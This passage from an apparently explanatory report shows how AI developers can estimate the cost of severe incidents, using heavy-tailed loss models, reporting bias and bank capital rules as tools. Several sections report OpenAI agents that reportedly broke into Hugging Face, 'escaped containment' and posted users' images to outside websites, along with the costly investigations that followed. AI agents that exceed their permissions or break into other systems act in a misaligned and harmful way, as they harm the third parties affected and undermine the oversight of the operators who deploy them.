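A frequency also depends on what the planner counts as one incident. In the public AI Incident Database, *Incident 1604* covers the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A separate entry covers OpenAI agents that reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites in 53 instances. A planner could count those instances as one incident or as 53. Events with a common cause usually lead to a single investigation and often a single lawsuit, so it makes sense to count them once. Insurers likewise count a hurricane that damages thousands of homes as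 one event.

### Adding and adjusting other organisations' losses

Other organisations' histories can make up for a short record. If a severe incident has a 2% chance of happening each year, a single firm's ten-year record has an 82% chance of containing none. Ten-year records from twenty similar firms provide 200 firm-years, and the chance that they include no severe incident is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. The planner needs to include the firms that suffered no loss, because the frequency can't be calculated from the victims alone.

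This works less well for the developers of the most capable AI models, because there are few of them. Six developers over four years would provide only 24 firm-years. At the same 2%, the chance of seeing no severe incident would be 62%. These developers also use similar methods, so their incidents may cluster, in which case the 24 firm-years would contain less information than 24 independent ones.

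An outside loss also needs adjusting before it can stand in for one of the organisation's own. A common form of the adjustment is

adjusted loss = loss × (prices now / prices then) × (own size / other firm's size)ᵇ

The exponent *b* sets how strongly losses grow with size. If *b* is 1, a firm twice as large has losses twice as large, and if it is 0, size makes no difference. Research on banks has generally found that losses grow with size but much less than proportionally, which implies a *b* well below 1.

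Suppose a firm ten times the size of the planner's lost $200 million, and prices have risen 25% since. The loss is $250 million in today's prices. Scaled to the planner's firm, it is $25 million if the exponent *b* is 1 and about $141 million if *b* is 0.25. The choice of exponent affects the result far more than inflation does here, so a planner should try several values.

"Size" can also mean different things for different costs. Lost sales depend on revenue, the cost of searching logs depends on the number of logs, and legal damages depend on the number of people or works affected. A planner who knows the breakdown of an outside loss should therefore adjust each kind of cost separately.

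Frequencies need a similar adjustment for exposure, the amount of activity that could go wrong. Suppose a developer had one serious incident in 10 million agent tasks last year and expects to run 50 million next year. At the same rate per task, it should expect five incidents, so planning for one again would ignore the growth in activity. Better safeguards could lower the estimate, and more capable agents could raise it.

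### What outside data leave out

Loss records built from press reports tend to overstate the average loss, because organisations rarely announce small losses and journalists write about large ones. In a hypothetical industry, 1,000 incidents in one year cost $100,000 each and ten cost $50 million each, for a total of $600 million. If the press covers all ten large incidents but only 1% of the small ones, a researcher working from press reports would find twenty incidents with an average cost of about $25 million, while the true average is about $594,000.

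The researcher's total is still nearly right, at $501 million, because the missing incidents were cheap. The serious error comes from combining sources. Suppose a planner takes the true number of incidents, 1,010, from internal logs and multiplies it by the average cost in press reports, getting $25.3 billion, 42 times the true total. Estimates of frequency and severity must therefore cover the same set of incidents. A planner can ensure this by setting a threshold, say $10 million, above which nearly every loss becomes public, and using outside data only for losses above it.

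Public collections of AI incidents have further limits. The OECD's monitor gathers incidents automatically from news reports, so it is unlikely to include a failure that no journalist hears about. Its entry on the break-in is titled *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The AI Incident Database's entry on the same break-in draws on press articles and company statements and gives no cost. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) shows that the number of reported AI incidents has grown over time, but some of that growth could come from more reporting. The article also explains that insurers lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses.

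Developers may not know about their own incidents until they look for them. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that Anthropic checked its systems after the OpenAI break-in and found three similar but unrelated cases. The number of known incidents rose because Anthropic searched, though the actual risk may not have changed.

Confidential settlements also distort the public record of losses. Companies settle many claims privately, so the published amounts come mostly from jury verdicts and from class action settlements, which need a judge's approval. EconoFact cites a 2025 Florida verdict of more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. Courts can reduce a verdict on appeal, so the planner should note whether an amount is final.

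When a company moves engineers to deal with an incident, outsiders rarely learn how many it moved or what else they would have built. The published cost of a severe incident leaves out this lost work, so it is too low. The average published loss can still be too high, because small incidents are missing from the public record.

Banks reduce these problems by sharing data. ORX, an association of financial firms, collects its members' records of losses of €20,000 or more and sends the pooled data back to them without names. AI developers could set up something similar, but with so few members, each could often guess which developer had suffered a given loss.

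### What OpenAI's investigations have cost

According to OpenAI's running page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the Hugging Face break-in is the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. The break-in's costs so far come from two investigations.

The first focused on the break-in itself. By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of time on GPUs, the kind of chip that runs AI models, on it. OpenAI put no price on this, but three infrastructure experts told Forlini that the computing time was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips. Her best guess was about $7 million.

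The second investigation is a search of past agent activity for other cases. Zahn quotes an update of 30 September 2026 in which OpenAI said it was working back month by month through about 50 petabytes of records, using about 7,000 GPUs "at a cost of over half a million dollars a day". AI models narrow the results before human investigators look at individual cases.

The daily figure works out at about $3 per GPU hour. At that price, the 3 million GPU hours of the first investigation would have cost $9 million. This is well within the experts' range, even though the two figures come from different people.

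OpenAI has not given an end date. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* notes only that the company expected the review to take months. At exactly $500,000 a day, the second investigation would cost:

| Length of review | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three months (91 days) | $45.5 million |
| Six months (182 days) | $91 million |
| Twelve months (365 days) | $182.5 million |

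These are lower limits if the rate holds, since OpenAI said "over" half a million. But the rate may change, because OpenAI could use fewer GPUs once it has searched the most recent records, or more if it finds another serious case. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) repeated the rate on 5 October, when it was still the latest available.

The daily figure appears to cover only the GPUs, so it would leave out the investigators' salaries, the lawyers who handle the notices and outside advisers. OpenAI (2026) named the security firm CrowdStrike as one of those advisers in a 29 July update to its first announcement of the incident, but the fees are unknown.

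The number of notices has grown as the search has continued. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reported that the company had notified "dozens" of third parties as of 25 September. Five days later the company gave a count of more than 100 organisations as of 26 September. Zahn mentioned four Australian government bodies, and Kitson reported a sixth two days later. OpenAI stresses that a notice does not mean that anyone's system was compromised, so 100 notices should not be counted as 100 break-ins. But each notice takes staff and legal time, and every $10,000 of that time per notice would add about $1 million for 100 organisations.

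### Paused training and diverted staff

OpenAI also slowed its own research. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), the company said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount.

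The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had also shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems, according to a quote from Heath in the AI newsletter thezvi.

This makes it easy to count the same GPUs twice. Suppose a developer pauses a training run on 10,000 GPUs for 14 days. At $3 per GPU hour, the idle chips cost about $10 million. But if the developer uses those chips to search its logs, the cost of the investigation already includes that $10 million. Forlini raises the possibility that OpenAI's first investigation similarly used computing power from the existing research budget. OpenAI would then have spent little extra cash but given up a good deal of research.

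Delaying a product may cost more than the chips do. If the invented developer's pause postponed a release by the same 14 days, and the release would have earned $5 million a day in profit, the delay would cost $70 million. This is an upper estimate, because some of that profit might arrive later. OpenAI also delayed a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders have no good way to estimate the profit it would have made in the meantime.

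The continuing cost of the new monitoring systems belongs in the ordinary safety budget, because OpenAI will have to run them whether or not it has another incident. A planner who also entered that cost as a loss from the July incident would overstate what the incident cost.

### Settlements, lawsuits and requests for compensation

The largest publicly known legal cost at an AI developer so far came from a copyright lawsuit unrelated to agents. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and EconoFact describes this as the largest copyright settlement in history. Anthropic is reportedly paying some of it from its own funds, but it is unclear how much.

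Anthropic settled a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries for about $3,000 per work, covering about 500,000 works. Similar claims can therefore be scaled by the number of works. A developer facing one over 50,000 books could start from an estimate of $150 million, whatever its revenue. A planner should keep such claims separate from safety incidents when estimating frequencies, because their causes are different. The settlement is still useful evidence of how large a legal claim can become when a small amount per item applies to hundreds of thousands of items.

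The legal cost of the Hugging Face break-in is not yet known. On 4 August, State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that they intended to take "decisive action" to protect their citizens. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group that was not a victim of the break-in, sued the company (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its technology from entering other organisations' systems without permission, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit baseless. If OpenAI lost, its main cost might be complying with the order. By early October, neither the letter nor the lawsuit had led to any publicly reported penalty or settlement.

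Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that its chief executive instead asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power for work on security tools. The request should not enter a loss record as a cost unless OpenAI agrees to it. Even then, $100 million might overstate the cost to OpenAI. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earns a 70% margin on its computing power, so if the request referred to list prices, meeting it would cost OpenAI about $30 million.

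The same caution applies to Australia, where OpenAI is offering the affected agencies credits from a $1 billion fund called Daybreak. Only the credits they use because of the incident count towards its cost.

Some costs also fall on other organisations. Hugging Face had to contain the break-in and review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Website owners may have to clean up pages where agents posted messages. OpenAI would record these costs only if it compensated the victims, but a public body measuring the total harm should include them.

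Put together, the costs that AI developers have faced since 2025 look like this:

| Cost | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | Disclosed |
| OpenAI's review of past agent activity | Over $500,000 a day | Disclosed rate, unknown total |
| OpenAI's investigation up to early August | $4 million to $15 million | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI's paused training and delayed models | No figure | Disclosed events, unknown cost |
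| OpenAI's staff moved to security | No figure | Disclosed move, unknown cost |
| OpenAI's outside advisers and lawyers | No figure | Unknown |
| OpenAI's credits for Australian agencies | No figure | Disclosed offer, unknown cost |
| Lawsuit and possible state action against OpenAI | No figure | Unknown |
| Hugging Face's own response | No figure | Unknown |

Together, the two investigations cost OpenAI roughly $50 million in computing if the second lasts three months and $200 million if it lasts twelve. Both totals are below the $500 million assumed for the invented developer's severe incident, but they leave out every item in the table that has no figure.

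### How two severe cyber losses grew

The accounts of companies with older incidents give some idea of how the missing costs might develop. In 2017, hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. Equifax recorded about $164 million of costs from the breach that year. By the end of 2019 the total had reached about $1.7 billion, before deducting $125 million of insurance payments. Much of the increase came from legal claims, for which Equifax recorded $690 million in early 2019 alone. The total includes large sums for new technology and security, some of which the Basel rule would exclude as improvements.

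At UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, most of the cost came sooner. In February 2024, criminals attacked its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments. In April, UnitedHealth expected the attack to cost between $1.35 billion and $1.6 billion that year. It raised the estimate in July and again in October, and the final figure for 2024 was about $3.1 billion. About $2.2 billion of this went on the direct response and the rest was lost business. The company also lent about $9 billion to doctors and hospitals waiting for payments. It had to find this cash at once, although it would lose only what the borrowers failed to repay.

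The Equifax total grew to about ten times its first-year figure, and UnitedHealth's loss to about twice its first estimate. These two cases are well known because they became so expensive, so an AI developer should not multiply every early estimate by two or ten. But they are a good reason to keep an entry open for several years, especially while legal claims are pending. OpenAI had been incurring its costs for less than three months when it published its daily rate.

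Scaling losses by revenue can also be unreliable. Equifax lost about half its annual revenue, while UnitedHealth lost less than 1%. For a developer with $1 billion in annual revenue, the same proportions would give losses of about $500 million and $8 million. A planner can narrow that range by comparing what each company had at stake, such as the number of people whose data it held or the payments that stopped when its systems failed.

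## Estimating severe losses with heavy-tailed models

Even after a planner has added other firms' cases, a loss record will contain few losses as large as those of Equifax or UnitedHealth. But the fairly large losses in the record are evidence of how common larger ones are. Suppose that losses above $20 million are 44% as common as losses above $10 million, and that losses above $40 million are 44% as common as losses above $20 million. A planner might guess that the same ratio holds at $80 million and $160 million. Heavy-tailed models make this guess mathematically precise, so planners can use them to estimate how often incidents larger than any in the record will occur. But the estimate depends heavily on the ratio, which is hard to measure from a short record.

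### How a threshold model works

Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, describe a model that analysts use widely for banks' operational losses and have also applied to cyber losses. It treats a year's loss as a sum,

yearly loss = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

where N is the number of incidents in the year and each X is the cost of one incident. The analyst builds the model in four steps:

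1. Separate frequency from severity, by recording how many incidents happened each year and, in another list, what each one cost.
2. Choose a high threshold *u*, such as $10 million, and work out the average number of incidents a year that cost more than this. Call this number λ.
3. Fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, which are the amounts by which the large losses exceed the threshold.
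4. Simulate thousands of years. For each year, a computer draws a number of large incidents, draws a cost for each from the fitted curve, and adds them up. The analyst then adds the average cost of ordinary incidents.

The generalised Pareto distribution gives the chance that an excess is larger than *y* as

P(excess > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of the excesses. The shape ξ (xi) sets how slowly the chance falls as *y* grows, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail.

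Analysts use this curve because of a theorem that Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s. For nearly all the loss distributions used in practice, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the smaller losses look like. An AI developer can therefore model its disasters without modelling its routine outages. The theorem doesn't specify the threshold, but a common rule of thumb is to use the largest 5% of losses.

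### The tail index

The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto law, under which the chance that a loss above the threshold also exceeds a larger amount *x* is

P(X > *x*) = (*u*/*x*)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, the number that says how fast the chance of a loss falls as its size grows. Each doubling of the size multiplies the chance by 2^(−α), which is a quarter if the index is 2 and a half if it is 1. The Pareto law is a special case of the generalised Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/α and β = ξ*u*. The mean loss is

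mean = α*u* / (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or below.

With a threshold of $10 million, the mean is $20 million at an index of 2, $60 million at 1.2 and $110 million at 1.1. Small errors in the index change the mean much more as the index approaches 1.

An index of 1.2 produces the 44% ratio from the start of this section. Half of all incidents above $10 million then cost less than $18 million, and 88% cost less than the mean of $60 million. Most of the expected cost therefore comes from a few incidents. Under the Pareto law, the costliest fraction *p* of incidents carries a share *p*^(1 − 1/α) of the expected total. For the costliest 1% at an index of 1.2, this is

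0.01^(1/6) = 0.46, or about 46%.

The costliest 1% of incidents cost more than $464 million each. A record of 30 incidents has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of containing none of them, and the average of such a record will typically be around $32 million, little more than half of the true mean. If the tail index were 2, the costliest 1% would account for only 10% of the total cost, so a planner could miss them without much harm.

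#### A heavy-tailed version of the invented developer

So far, the invented developer's severe incident has always cost exactly $500 million. Suppose instead that large incidents vary in cost. The developer has one above $10 million every six years on average, and the costs follow a Pareto law with an index of 1.2. Their mean is $60 million, so they add $10 million a year to the $2 million of ordinary costs. The expected annual loss is still $12 million. (These figures are as invented as the earlier ones.)

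To simulate the cost of a large incident, the computer picks a random number *r* between 0 and 1 and calculates $10 million × *r*^(−1/1.2). If *r* is 0.5, the incident costs $18 million, and if *r* is 0.01, it costs $464 million.

Simulation is a poor way to estimate the mean here. About 29% of the expected cost of large incidents comes from incidents above $4.8 billion, which this developer would suffer less than once in 10,000 years. A simulation of 10,000 years might well contain none. It is better to calculate the mean by formula and use simulation to study the range of bad years. The developer should also consider whether it could lose $4.8 billion at all.

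### Loss quantiles and expected shortfall

Because no single year's loss resembles the expected annual loss, a planner also needs to measure how bad a year could be. One measure is the loss quantile, which banks and insurers call value at risk. It is the yearly loss that has only a stated probability, such as 1%, of being exceeded. Another is expected shortfall, the average loss across a stated share of the worst years, such as the worst 1%.

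The original invented developer shows how they differ. It loses $2 million in 98% of years and $502 million in the other 2%. The loss exceeded in 5% of years is therefore only $2 million, because the chance of losing more than that is 2%. But the loss exceeded in 1% of years is $502 million. The worst 5% of years consist of the 2% with a severe incident and another 3% without one, so their average is

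(0.02 × $502 million + 0.03 × $2 million) / 0.05 = $202 million.

A loss quantile can leave out a disaster that is slightly rarer than the chosen probability. If the developer's severe incident had a yearly chance of 0.9%, the loss exceeded in 1% of years would drop from $502 million to $2 million, while the expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years, would drop only to $452 million. Expected shortfall is therefore safer, although it may not match the loss in any actual year.

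The two versions of the invented developer have the same expected annual loss but quite different bad years:

| Invented figures | Severe incident always costs $500 million | Cost of large incidents varies, index 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $12 million | $12 million |
| Loss exceeded in 5% of years | $2 million | about $31 million |
| Average of the worst 5% of years | $202 million | about $170 million |
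| Loss exceeded in 1% of years | $502 million | about $110 million |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | $502 million | about $630 million |

In the heavy-tailed version, a reserve of $110 million would be enough in 99 years out of 100. In the remaining year, the shortfall would average more than $500 million.

The generalised Pareto distribution has formulas for both measures. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, give them for single losses. If a share *h* of all losses exceeds the threshold, then the loss Q that only a smaller share *s* exceeds, and the average loss ES within that share, are

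Q = *u* + (β/ξ) × [(*h*/*s*)^ξ − 1]

ES = (Q + β − ξ*u*) / (1 − ξ), provided that ξ is below 1.

A planner can use the same formulas for whole years by replacing *h* with λ and treating *s* as a share of years. This is a good approximation when *s* is small, because most of the cost in a very bad year usually comes from one incident. For the heavy-tailed version of the invented developer, λ is 1/6 and *s* is 0.01, so Q is $10 million × 16.7^(1/1.2), or about $104 million. The table's figure of $110 million also includes ordinary costs and the occasional second large incident.

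Regulators have used both measures. Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, is based on the loss exceeded in one year out of 200. Bank rules for market risk have moved from loss quantiles to expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

### What bank and cyber losses look like

The largest early test of threshold models used banks' operational losses. In *The modelling of operational risk*, Moscadelli analysed more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee in 2002. He pooled the losses within each of eight business lines, such as retail banking or trading, and compared conventional insurance models with the threshold model, which described the largest losses well.

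The fitted tails were extremely heavy. Chen and Wang report that Moscadelli's tail indices ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight were below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but only two were significantly below 1 at the 95% level. The other four could be below 1 because of sampling error, even if the true means are finite.

Pooling losses across banks may have made the tails look heavier than any one bank's. A small bank cannot lose as much as a large one, so the spread of pooled losses partly reflects differences in bank size. Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann raised a broader doubt in *Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk*, arguing that operational losses are so irregular that they barely meet the assumptions of the theory behind threshold models.

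Chen and Wang cite two studies by Eling and co-authors that found tail indices between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses. One of the studies used 1,579 cyber incidents from a database of operational losses.

Dacorogna and colleagues had far more data and found a lighter tail. They used complaints to the Gendarmerie Nationale, the French police force that covers rural areas and small towns. From July 2015 to April 2019, 60,985 complaints stated a loss, with an average of €3,476. Their algorithm set a threshold of about €10,000, which 3.4% of the losses exceeded, and gave a tail index of 1.24. They concluded that the mean is most probably finite and that cyber risk is therefore insurable.

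For these data, the algorithm's ξ is 0.81, so the quantile formulas put the loss exceeded by 2.5% of complaints at about €10,000 × (0.034/0.025)^0.81, or €12,800. Dividing that loss by 1 − 0.81 gives an average of about €67,000 for the costliest 2.5%, which is 19 times the overall average. The ratio calculated directly from the data is 23.

However, a more standard method, which fitted frequency and severity together, gave a tail index of about 1.02, with a 95% range of about 0.97 to 1.08. That range includes values at which the mean loss is infinite. The researchers preferred 1.24 because that curve fitted the largest losses better. The choice greatly affects the estimate, because with 1.02 the last step of the calculation would divide by about 0.02 instead of 0.19.

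These complaints came mostly from individuals and small businesses, and 87% were about fraud. They show that even modest cyber losses can have a heavy tail, but they are weak evidence about the tail index of an AI developer's losses.

Chen and Wang list similar estimates from other fields:

| Kind of loss | Tail index | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Bank operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 | Chen and Wang, from Moscadelli |
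| Cyber losses in two studies | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| French cyber complaints | 1.24 or about 1.02 | Dacorogna and colleagues |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 | Chen and Wang |
| Firefighting costs in Alberta, Canada | about 0.85 | Chen and Wang |
| Fraud detected in firms | 0.65 | Chen and Wang |

Chen and Wang chose these examples to show where infinite-mean models arise, so the list is not a representative sample of all losses. It does show that an index near 1 would not be unusual for AI incidents, though nobody has enough data to estimate their index directly.

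### How badly a short record measures the index

The Hill estimator, the most common estimate of the tail index, is simple enough to calculate by hand. The analyst divides each large loss by the threshold, takes the natural logarithm of each ratio, averages the logarithms, and divides 1 by the result. Suppose five losses exceed a $10 million threshold: $12 million, $15 million, $20 million, $40 million and $200 million. The logarithms average 1.13, so the index is 0.88 and the estimated mean is infinite. Without the largest loss, the index would be 1.50 and the estimated mean would be $30 million. If an appeal court halved the largest loss to $100 million, the index would be 1.01.

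The estimate becomes more precise only slowly as losses accumulate. Its standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. With 30 losses and a true index of 1.2, the standard error is 0.22, so estimates between about 0.8 and 1.6 would be unsurprising. To estimate the index to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, an analyst would need about 550 losses above the threshold. At the invented developer's rate of one large incident every six years, collecting that many would take about 3,300 firm-years.

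#### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold gives the analyst more losses but includes some that do not follow the tail's pattern, while a high threshold leaves very few. Analysts usually estimate the tail index at many thresholds and look for a range where it stays about the same, though some datasets have no such range. For the Alberta firefighting costs, the range begins near the top 5% of fires.

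Dacorogna and colleagues compared their algorithm with other ways of choosing the threshold for the French complaints. The index varied from 1.15 to 1.61 depending on the method. Among the methods whose thresholds allowed the comparison, the average of the costliest 2.5% of losses ranged from 17 to 47 times the overall average. The data included almost 61,000 losses, so a planner with a few dozen should expect the choice of threshold to matter at least as much.

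*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of ignoring the threshold. The researchers used a commercial database from the firm Advisen, which lists more than 132,000 cyber events. Fewer than 3% of these had both a recorded loss and the company details they needed. In one set of estimates, they fitted a Pareto law to each industry's losses from the smallest upward, and most of the indices were below 0.4.

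Taken literally, such low indices are implausible. For the information industry, one method gave an index of 0.09 starting from a loss of $1, which implies that 13% of losses would exceed $5 billion. That would be about 90 of the industry's 668 recorded losses, but the largest was $5 billion. The estimates describe the whole range of losses, half of which were below $38,000, and should not be used for the tail.

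#### Doubtful and missing losses

Peters and colleagues also doubt the accuracy of the largest reported losses. Losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded, and some are court awards that nobody will ever pay in full, so they tried an estimator that leaves out the top few losses. This is less crude than dropping the highest year from an average, because the estimator assumes that the Pareto law still holds and uses the next-largest losses to infer how heavy the tail is.

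In the five industries with the most records, the index kept changing with the number of losses removed, and so did the premium that a company with $1 billion of wealth would pay for insurance. If a few doubtful losses had caused the heavy tails, the estimates should have settled down once those losses were gone.

Missing losses can also bias the index. If larger losses are more likely to be reported, even among those above the threshold, the tail will look too heavy. Suppose the chance of a report rises by 15% each time the loss doubles, from 40% at $10 million to 100% at $1 billion. A true index of 1.2 would then look like 1.0, and an analyst would conclude that the mean is infinite when it is really $60 million.

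#### Which results survive an uncertain index

Some of the model's results depend much more on the index than others do. The table below varies only the index and keeps the invented developer's rate at one incident above $10 million every six years. It leaves out ordinary costs.

| Tail index | Expected yearly cost | Largest incident of the year, exceeded in 1% of years | Exceeded in 0.1% of years |
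|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $5 million | $65 million | $303 million |
| 1.2 | $10 million | $104 million | $710 million |
| 1.0 | infinite | $166 million | $1.7 billion |
| 0.9 | infinite | $227 million | $2.9 billion |
| 0.7 | infinite | $553 million | $14.9 billion |

If the planner knows only that the index lies between 0.9 and 1.5, the expected cost could be anything from $5 million upward. The loss exceeded in 1% of years is known to within a factor of about 3.5, and the loss exceeded in 0.1% of years to within a factor of almost ten. A planner with little data should therefore rely more on moderately rare losses, such as the loss exceeded in 1% of years, than on the mean or the loss exceeded in 0.1% of years.

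Malavasi and colleagues mention scenario analysis as another way to handle scarce data. Experts describe the worst cases and judge how likely they are, instead of fitting a curve to five points, but their probabilities may be no better founded than the curve. The two methods work best as checks on each other. If the experts think a $500 million incident has a 2% chance each year and the fitted model gives 0.15%, as in the heavy-tailed version of the invented developer's case, someone needs to explain the difference.

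### What an infinite mean implies for a budget

If the tail index is 1 or below, there is no expected annual loss to base a baseline on. Planners can still average the recorded losses, but that average tends to rise as the record grows, because eventually a new loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined. At an index of 0.7, a record ten times as long typically has an average about 2.7 times as high. Two planners could therefore use the same method on the same risk and get very different baselines just because one had more years of data.

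Expected shortfall is also infinite because it averages the worst losses, such as those in the worst 1% of years. Loss quantiles remain finite, as the last table shows, so a planner can still estimate how much money would be enough in 99 years out of 100.

Sharing the risk with other firms stops helping too. Suppose two firms with independent losses split their combined cost equally. If the index is 1.5, this reduces each firm's chance of paying a given very large amount by about 29%. If the index is 0.7, it increases that chance by about 23%, because each firm now also pays half of the other's severe losses, which are frequent enough to outweigh the benefit of halving its own. Chen and Wang stress that many familiar results reverse like this when the mean is infinite, and they advise great caution with standard methods whenever an infinite mean cannot be ruled out.

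Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, object to infinite-mean models because a bank's losses have an upper limit. Such a model allows a bank worth $10 billion to lose $15 billion, but a $10 billion loss would already ruin it, so the larger loss is no worse for the bank. With an upper limit, losses must have a finite mean. Past data seem to have an infinite mean only because no loss has yet come near the limit.

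Chen and Wang's objection to such limits, that the mean may vary with the one chosen, matters more at some tail indices than at others. The table gives the expected yearly cost of the invented developer's large incidents if any loss above the limit counts as equal to the limit:

| Tail index | Limit of $1 billion | Limit of $10 billion | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $4.7 million | $4.9 million | $5 million |
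| 1.2 | $6.7 million | $7.9 million | $10 million |
| 1.0 | $9.3 million | $13.2 million | infinite |
| 0.7 | $18.2 million | $40.2 million | infinite |

When the tail index is 1.5, the limit hardly affects the expected cost, so Chen and Wang's objection does not apply. When the index is 0.7, raising the limit tenfold more than doubles the expected cost. The limit keeps the mean finite, as Cirillo and Taleb maintain, but most of that mean depends on losses that nobody has seen and on a limit that the planner had to choose.

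The two sides disagree less about budgeting than they seem to, since both reject the average of past losses as an estimate of the mean when the tail is this heavy. A planner can set a limit, as Cirillo and Taleb do, and address Chen and Wang's objection by showing the result for several limits.

### Cirillo and Taleb's method for bounded losses

There is more than one way to build a limit into a heavy-tailed model. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, distinguish three. An analyst can cut the curve off at the limit and scale up the rest so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Or the analyst can count every larger loss as equal to the limit, as in the table above. Taleb and Cirillo prefer a smooth transformation, because the other two leave an abrupt break in the curve at the limit. Their method has four steps:

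1. Choose a lower bound *L* and an upper limit *H* for a loss *y*.
2. Convert each loss into a stretched value *z* = *L* − *H* × ln((*H* − *y*) / (*H* − *L*)), which has no upper limit.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the large values of *z*, in the ordinary way.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the mean, loss quantile or expected shortfall of the original losses, reversing the conversion.

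The conversion barely changes losses far below the limit. With a lower bound of $10 million and a limit of $10 billion, a loss of $100 million becomes $100.5 million, but a loss of $5 billion becomes $6.9 billion, and one of $9 billion becomes $23 billion. Since nearly all recorded losses are far below the limit, the conversion has little effect on the fitted index.

Cirillo and Taleb call the result the "shadow" mean, because it is not visible in the data. For losses above a threshold *u*, it is

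shadow mean = *u* + (*H* − *u*) × *e*^*k* × *k*^α × Γ(1 − α, *k*), where *k* = ασ/*H*

Here σ is the fitted scale, and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which standard statistical software can calculate. The formula gives a finite mean even when α is below 1. Expected shortfall is then finite too, so the planner can again estimate the average cost of the worst 1% of years.

For the invented developer with an index of 0.7, a threshold of $10 million and a limit of $1 billion, the shadow mean is about $96 million per large incident. Cutting off the curve at the limit would give $72 million, and counting larger losses as equal to the limit would give $109 million. Raising the limit to $10 billion increases the shadow mean to $214 million, so in this example the choice of limit affects the estimate more than the choice among the three methods.

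Cirillo and Taleb use the firm's value as the limit because its owners cannot lose more than that. This makes sense for the firm's own accounts but, as they note, leaves out losses to others. If the hypothetical developer were worth $1 billion and caused $5 billion of damage, most of the harm would fall on its victims or the public. A government deciding how much insurance the developer should carry would need a higher limit.

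### Why bank regulators gave up firms' own models

The Basel II rules let banks use their own models to set capital for operational losses. A bank had to hold enough to cover its losses in 99.9% of years. As Malavasi and colleagues describe, the models had to draw on the bank's own losses, other banks' losses, scenario analysis, and factors reflecting the bank's business and controls. Many banks used threshold models for the tail.

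The Basel Committee proposed withdrawing this option in 2016 and did so in its final rules of December 2017. It argued that the models were too complex and that banks' practices varied too widely for their results to be compared, which had weakened confidence in reported capital. Such differences can arise even from the same data. Two analysts could use the invented developer's 30 losses to defend tail indexes of 1.2 and 0.9, but their estimates of the one-in-a-thousand-year loss would be $710 million and $2.9 billion respectively.

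Capital is expensive, so banks also had a reason to prefer the lower figure, and a supervisor could not refute that figure with ten years of data.

The replacement is a standard formula that multiplies a measure of the bank's income by a rate that rises from 12% to 18% as the bank gets larger. The Basel version then adjusts the result for the bank's average yearly losses over the past ten years. If those losses are at the level where the adjustment has no effect, doubling them raises the bank's required capital by only about 24%. The EU and the UK chose to leave the adjustment out.

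A standard formula is easy to check and hard to manipulate, but it ignores differences between banks. An analysis of more than 42,000 losses published by the EBA, the EU's banking authority, found that net interest income (the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays) tracks total operational losses fairly well, which supports a formula based on income. But the analysis also found that one-in-a-thousand-year losses are much larger in some business lines than in others, and the formula barely reflects this.

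An AI developer setting its own budget does not need results that outsiders can compare across an industry, so the Basel Committee's decision is no reason for it to avoid threshold models. But the problem of incentives also applies here, so a manager who would have to fund a larger reserve should not choose the threshold, the tail index or the limit.

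## Budgeting for attackers who adapt

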